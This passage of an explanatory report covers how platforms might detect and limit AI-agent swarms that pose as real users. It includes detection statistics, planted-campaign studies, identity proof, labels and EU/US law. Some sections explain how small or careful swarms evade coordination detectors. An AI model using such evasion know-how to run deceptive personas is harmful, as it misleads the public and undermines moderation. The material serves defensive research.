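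The same loss of data limits the evidence for Menczer's view. A low chance of detection makes hidden swarms possible but isn't evidence that they exist, and fox8 isn't evidence of how common such networks were in 2023 or are now. Broad counts of automation add little. Marcus and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that about one in five accounts or posts in conversations about major events were automated, but that includes harmless services such as weather alerts and news feeds.

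Researchers also need better access to data to measure effects. Eady and colleagues could study the 2016 Russian campaign because they had a list of its accounts, the posts that reached each user, and those users' survey answers. For the operations of 2025 and 2026, the public has lists of some accounts, view counts that the operators may have inflated, and the operators' own progress reports.

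## Detecting swarms and limiting their reach

A moderator who suspects the retired postman might learn very little from reading his posts one by one. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people distinguished AI text from human text with only 50 to 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. Detection software is also unreliable, especially on short texts, and only careless programming exposed fox8.

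Three hundred accounts that work for one company leave traces that a single account does not. Many detectors compare accounts with each other to find groups whose members behave more alike than independent people would. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) explains that they look for identical text, similar posting times, or repeated promotion of the same links, hashtags and users. Newer detectors also compare what the posts mean.

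### Coincidence and coordination

Suppose every angler posts once a day, at a random minute between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. Two given members will post within five minutes of each other on about 1% of days. The chance that they do so on at least ten days out of thirty is about 4 in 10 trillion. The forum's two thousand members form about two million pairs, but the chance that even one innocent pair shows this pattern is below one in a million.

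If a moderator required only four matching days out of thirty, the chance of a match between any two unrelated people would be about 1 in 4,000. Across two million pairs, that would produce around 500 false matches.

These figures also assume that members choose when to post independently of one another, which real people often don't. If the woman who posts the water levels does so at seven every morning, forty anglers may reply within five minutes because they are waiting for the levels before they load the car. An organised protest looks even more suspicious. If a fishing club emails its members a letter against the dam, sixty real members who oppose the dam may post the same words and link within an hour.

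*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) therefore treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties. The club's protest is coordinated but authentic, while a single fake postman is inauthentic but acts alone. Researchers have done well at finding coordination but have had only limited success at telling whether it is authentic. People can also behave similarly without planning to. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends and memes can draw many people to the same content at once.

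There was good reason to expect fake accounts run by paid workers to stand out. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* found remarkably similar patterns in fake grassroots campaigns on several continents. It attributes them to workers who don't care about the cause and so put little effort into distinct personas, and to employers who can rarely afford to supervise them closely. This explanation doesn't apply to AI agents, because software can maintain three hundred life stories without needing any motivation.

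Investigators may also lose a clue to who is behind a campaign. Miriam Milzner, quoted by the Weizenbaum Institute, believes the effort put into a disguise reveals how much its makers would lose if exposed. Language models make an elaborate disguise easy to produce, so investigators can infer less from it about the operator's resources or motives.

### How small a group can hide

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, calculate when a coordinated group is large enough to find. For each pair of accounts that acted on the same item, such as a link, they measure the average time between the two accounts' actions. They then redraw the times at random and count how often chance alone produces a gap at least as short. This gives a p-value, p, which they turn into a score:

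score = −ln p − 1

Independent pairs have an average score of 0. A coordinated group of k accounts among n forms a block of pairs with higher scores, and the average score within the block is the strength of the signal. Practical methods can detect a small group if the signal exceeds

√n / (k − 1)

For groups larger than about √(2n), a lower threshold applies:

√(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

The table applies these formulas to the forum's two thousand real members plus a varying number of fake ones. The last column converts the signal to a typical p-value for a pair of fake accounts. For independent accounts, the typical value on this scale is 0.37.

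| Invented anglers | Signal needed | Typical p-value at that signal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Three hundred accounts are detectable even if each pair is hardly more synchronised than two strangers. Detecting twenty accounts requires a much stronger signal, and if that signal is below about 0.7, no test can reliably distinguish them from chance, however much computing power it uses. This is mildly reassuring, since a swarm large enough to fill the forum's feeds would also be the easiest to detect.

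The thresholds depend on an accurate estimate of how much similarity between accounts would arise by chance, which is hard to get. Iannucci and colleagues tested four models of chance on 26 influence operations whose accounts were already known. The simplest assumed only that accounts act at random times within an active period, while others allowed for daily routines or for the attention popular posts attract. The stricter models filtered out more of the innocent similarity, but also some of the real coordination.

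The researchers scored the results by F1, which combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation with the share of the operation's accounts that the method flags. A perfect score is 1. The best single trace, reposts of the same post, reached a median of 0.62. Across all seven kinds of trace, the best median was 0.40, about the same as the 0.39 of the best earlier method. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers gave their method the number of operation accounts to look for, which a moderator wouldn't know.

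In theory, combining M independent and equally strong kinds of trace reduces the signal needed for detection by a factor of √M. The gain was smaller in the real operations, partly because different accounts took part in different activities. With all the traces combined, typically only 4% to 22% of the flagged accounts belonged to the operation, depending on how chance was modeled.

Iannucci and colleagues also found an unusually dense group of similar accounts in almost every dataset, but that group was not always the operation, so finding one is not by itself evidence of a campaign. They cite a 2025 study by Pantè and colleagues in which earlier signs of coordination between states lost statistical support once the researchers included ordinary accounts for comparison.

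The simplest models of chance identified the known operations best, which suggests that these accounts did not try to be active at the same hours as ordinary people. Iannucci and colleagues think this may be because platforms catch the careless operations and researchers then use those as test cases. If so, the scores could overstate how well the methods would detect a careful swarm.

### Campaigns planted in real data

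Researchers can avoid that problem by writing a campaign themselves and hiding it among real posts, so they know exactly which posts are artificial. Grimme (2026) did this in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, published in PLOS ONE on 25 November. Universität Paderborn's *KI-generierte Kampagnen in sozialen Medien sichtbar machen* attributes the approach to researchers in Paderborn and in Münster, where Grimme is based.

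The study used GPT to write messages and embedded them in real streams of social media posts. It then compared several detectors that classify one message at a time. The best was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that can be trained to sort texts into categories. The method then added up the results by user, period and topic to look for "micro-campaigns", such as a burst of suspicious posts about one subject, and recovered clear campaign patterns in the artificial tests.

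Adding up verdicts helps because a detector that is too unreliable to judge one post can still reveal a change in the total. Suppose it catches 70% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. On a normal afternoon with 200 posts on the anglers' forum, it flags about 20, usually give or take four. If the swarm wrote 40 of the 200, it flags about 44, far outside the normal range. If the swarm wrote only five, it flags about 23, which is within that range. *Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) had already found the same limit. Unreliable detectors could reveal a campaign as long as it spread a large amount of artificial content at once.

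Grimme then applied the method to data from the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and of coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. This is weaker evidence than the results from the planted campaigns, because nobody has a list of which election posts AI wrote or who was behind them. Ordinary supporters also use chatbots to write posts, and a televised debate can prompt thousands of them to post about the same topic within an hour. The method can show investigators where to look for a campaign, but not how much of the activity came from hidden operators.

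In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) planted campaigns in data from Telegram, where channels broadcast to subscribers. They combined 5, 10 or 20 fake channels with up to 195 real ones that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. The fake channels mostly posted ordinary material but also promoted an invented story. The researchers measured how often a detector ranked a fake channel as more suspicious than a real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

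Detectors that relied on one obvious trace, such as a shared link, did very well when a campaign left that trace but performed close to chance when its operator avoided it. A detector that compared the meaning of posts, even between English and Russian, scored 1.00 on every campaign that promoted its story heavily, and 0.94 and 0.87 on the two faintest.

The detector is less useful than those two scores suggest. Each campaign had ten fake channels, but a moderator who checked the ten most suspicious channels would find on average one fake in the first campaign and fewer than one in the second. To catch eight of the ten fakes in the second campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the 195 real channels, or about 32.

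The errors varied by political group. In that campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of channels with alternative views on geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Another detector, which compared wording, wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the Iran war. Some of these groups are small, so the exact rates are unreliable. But real channels that relay the same news sources resemble a campaign, and a platform that acted on these results would punish some political communities much more than others.

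When a swarm wins people over, a detector can mistake them for part of it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram whose channels ran on a language model. Some of the simulated ordinary channels picked up the planted story and repeated it, and the detector then flagged many of them as part of the campaign. An angler who honestly came to agree with the postman could be wrongly flagged in the same way.

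Every detector failed in that simulation, mainly because the ordinary channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones. In the Science article, Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing detectors on simulated swarms, but such tests could be misleading unless the simulated public is as varied as the real one. Real platforms may also become harder to monitor as more people let AI write their posts.

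People in this field have long complained about false accusations. A researcher quoted in The Decoder's *Is ChatGPT making the social bot dystopia a reality* says others have repeatedly labelled large numbers of ordinary Twitter users as social bots.

### Making followers harder to win

Infiltration did the most damage in SimSoM, so Truong and colleagues first recommend making it harder, mainly by finding and removing deceptive accounts more effectively. In the model, reducing the follow probability from 0.1 to 0.01 raises relative quality from below 50% to above 70%. But halving each fake account's followers improves nothing if the operator opens twice as many accounts. Platforms would therefore have to limit new fake accounts as well as the number of followers fake accounts have. Truong and colleagues inferred their remedies from the results and did not simulate them.

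Platforms also have to remove swarms quickly, but reliable detection takes time. The calculation for the anglers needed a month of posts, and a swarm could befriend many users in that month. A platform that acts after a week will catch more swarms early but will also mistakenly suspend more genuine groups, such as fishing clubs.

Truong and colleagues also suggest that platforms challenge accounts that post at very high rates to prove they are human. A person flagged by mistake, such as an angler who posts forty times on the first day of the season, would lose a minute rather than their account, so even a poor detector is good enough for this. The challenge works against flooding, but an account can infiltrate a community without posting much.

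Another option is to limit how far or how widely any message can spread. Truong and colleagues cite models in which such caps reduced the share of distorted messages that users received. In those models, the distortions arose by chance, not through an adversary. A cap would also slow useful messages, such as flood warnings.

These measures depend on platforms that may not want to act. Fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that advertising revenue depends on, and users who can't recognise the fakes won't leave because of them. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want regulators to require continuous monitoring, with public audits. Platforms that refuse could lose access to advertising markets or app stores. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms it dislikes, and that politicians who benefit from manipulation have little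 reason to restrict it.

### Proof that an account is human

If every account needed a real person behind it, running three hundred invented anglers would take three hundred people. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of origin one of the most promising ways to raise the cost of mass manipulation, although they cite no trial of it. They prefer a system that lets users prove they are human and still post anonymously. A trusted organisation might check a person once and issue a cryptographic credential, which the platform could verify without learning the person's name.

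There are serious objections to verifying users. Millions of people online have no identity documents, and fingerprints or face scans create privacy risks. Dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if anyone can connect their posts to their names, so they would have to trust both the cryptography and the organisation that checked them. Criminals can also hijack verified accounts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest repeating the check from time to time, which would limit hijacking but give users more reason to worry about who is keeping records.

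They also mention a symbolic subscription fee. At one dollar a month, three hundred fake anglers would cost the dam company $300 a month, less than a consultant charges for a day's work. A fee high enough to stop the company would drive away many real members. Payment records might be more useful than the fee itself, since three hundred accounts paid for with one card are easy to connect. But the same records could expose a dissident.

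Even perfect proof that an account belongs to a real person wouldn't show who wrote its posts. The well-liked angler whom the company pays to publish AI-written messages would pass every check.

### Labels, warnings and open replies

Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm, explain why, and let users hide them. Users' own devices could calculate the scores behind the labels, so nobody else would learn what they read. The UK experiment in which a chatbot became less persuasive once people knew its aim offers some support for labelling. But that disclosure was accurate, and at the error rates from the hardest Telegram campaign, four out of five swarm labels would be wrong. If the shields learned from users' reports, a swarm could also approve its own posts and report its opponents.

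Platforms can instead warn users about the accounts they follow. Truong and colleagues suggest doing so when a user follows an account that posts low-quality content, or when an account they already follow changes its name or deletes large numbers of posts. Such behaviour is easier to establish than the presence of a hidden operator, though people also change their names for innocent reasons, such as marriage. Warning about low-quality content requires someone to judge quality, and it would miss a synthetic consensus made of true statements.

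Platforms can also try to prepare people for manipulation. Truong and colleagues cite research in which reminders to think about accuracy improved what people posted and reshared, but flooding made the reminders less effective. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* describes a 30-second video that teaches viewers to recognise emotional manipulation, and reports that several laboratory studies have replicated its effect. That skill would help more against an outrageous fake video than against twenty relaxed posts about fishing, which manipulate readers by making it seem that many people agree.

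The most controversial proposal is to deploy clearly labelled AI agents to correct false claims in communities under attack. Conversations with AI have reduced volunteers' belief in conspiracy theories, so the method can work on people who agree to talk. However, users who opposed their neighbours' views in the polarization simulations sometimes made polarization worse, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that too many defensive messages could drown out people. They also consider these agents perhaps the most dangerous remedy, because a government could use them to promote itself or suppress dissent. They would allow the agents only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation, and verified evidence of a campaign.

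### Cutting the profits

Private companies sell everything from fake likes to complete influence campaigns, often cheaply. Schroeder and colleagues want to make this business less profitable. Platforms would pay nothing for content that malicious swarms spread, ignore fake engagement when they rank posts, and publish independently audited figures on bot traffic. The rules would also cover political parties and their contractors.

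This could work against networks that want advertising money or sell popularity. It would do much less against a government with political aims or the dam company, which expects to earn its money from the dam. It also depends on the same detectors as the other remedies. Wrongly cutting off revenue could close a small news site, a more serious harm than the annoyance a mistaken label may cause, so platforms would need better evidence and a way to appeal. Ignoring suspicious likes when ranking posts is gentler, because the posts stay online.

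### Opening the data

Outside researchers can't check a platform's detectors without the platform's data. Schroeder and colleagues call for access that protects users' privacy, and for platforms to disclose promptly when they flag accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. For the anglers' forum, this might mean releasing posting times and follower links without names. But in a small community, a regular poster may be easy to recognise from posting times alone. Controlled research environments reduce this risk, but somebody has to decide which researchers get access.

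The proposed AI Influence Observatory would connect universities, non-profits and international institutions. Its members would agree on standards of evidence, combine technical signals with journalism and whistleblowers' reports, and publish verified accounts of incidents. A separate international body could investigate serious cases that cross borders. Regulators could then act on shared evidence, but the observatory would have no power to punish anyone.

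The observatory would fill a gap, because no single company sees a whole operation. But it would depend on voluntary cooperation from companies and governments that may have something to hide. It could also spread distrust by publishing weak cases, so it would need to state how likely each accusation is to be wrong.

### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can read. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, gave systems already on the market a few extra months to add this marking. Anyone who uses AI to write published text on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed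 the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties are useful against companies that sell the tools openly, but not against operators who create fake personas and have no intention of disclosing them.

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a threshold far above the size of the anglers' forum. These platforms must assess and reduce serious risks, including those from fake or automated accounts, and give qualified researchers access to public data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by regulators have also been able to apply for non-public data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access and partly because its paid blue check mark misled users about which accounts it had verified.

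The United States has no comparable federal law on manipulation risks or researchers' access. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A law that required everyone to post under a verified name would probably face a strong constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995. Since July 2019, California has prohibited the use of bots that hide their artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote. That law covers only sites with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, so it would not protect the anglers either.
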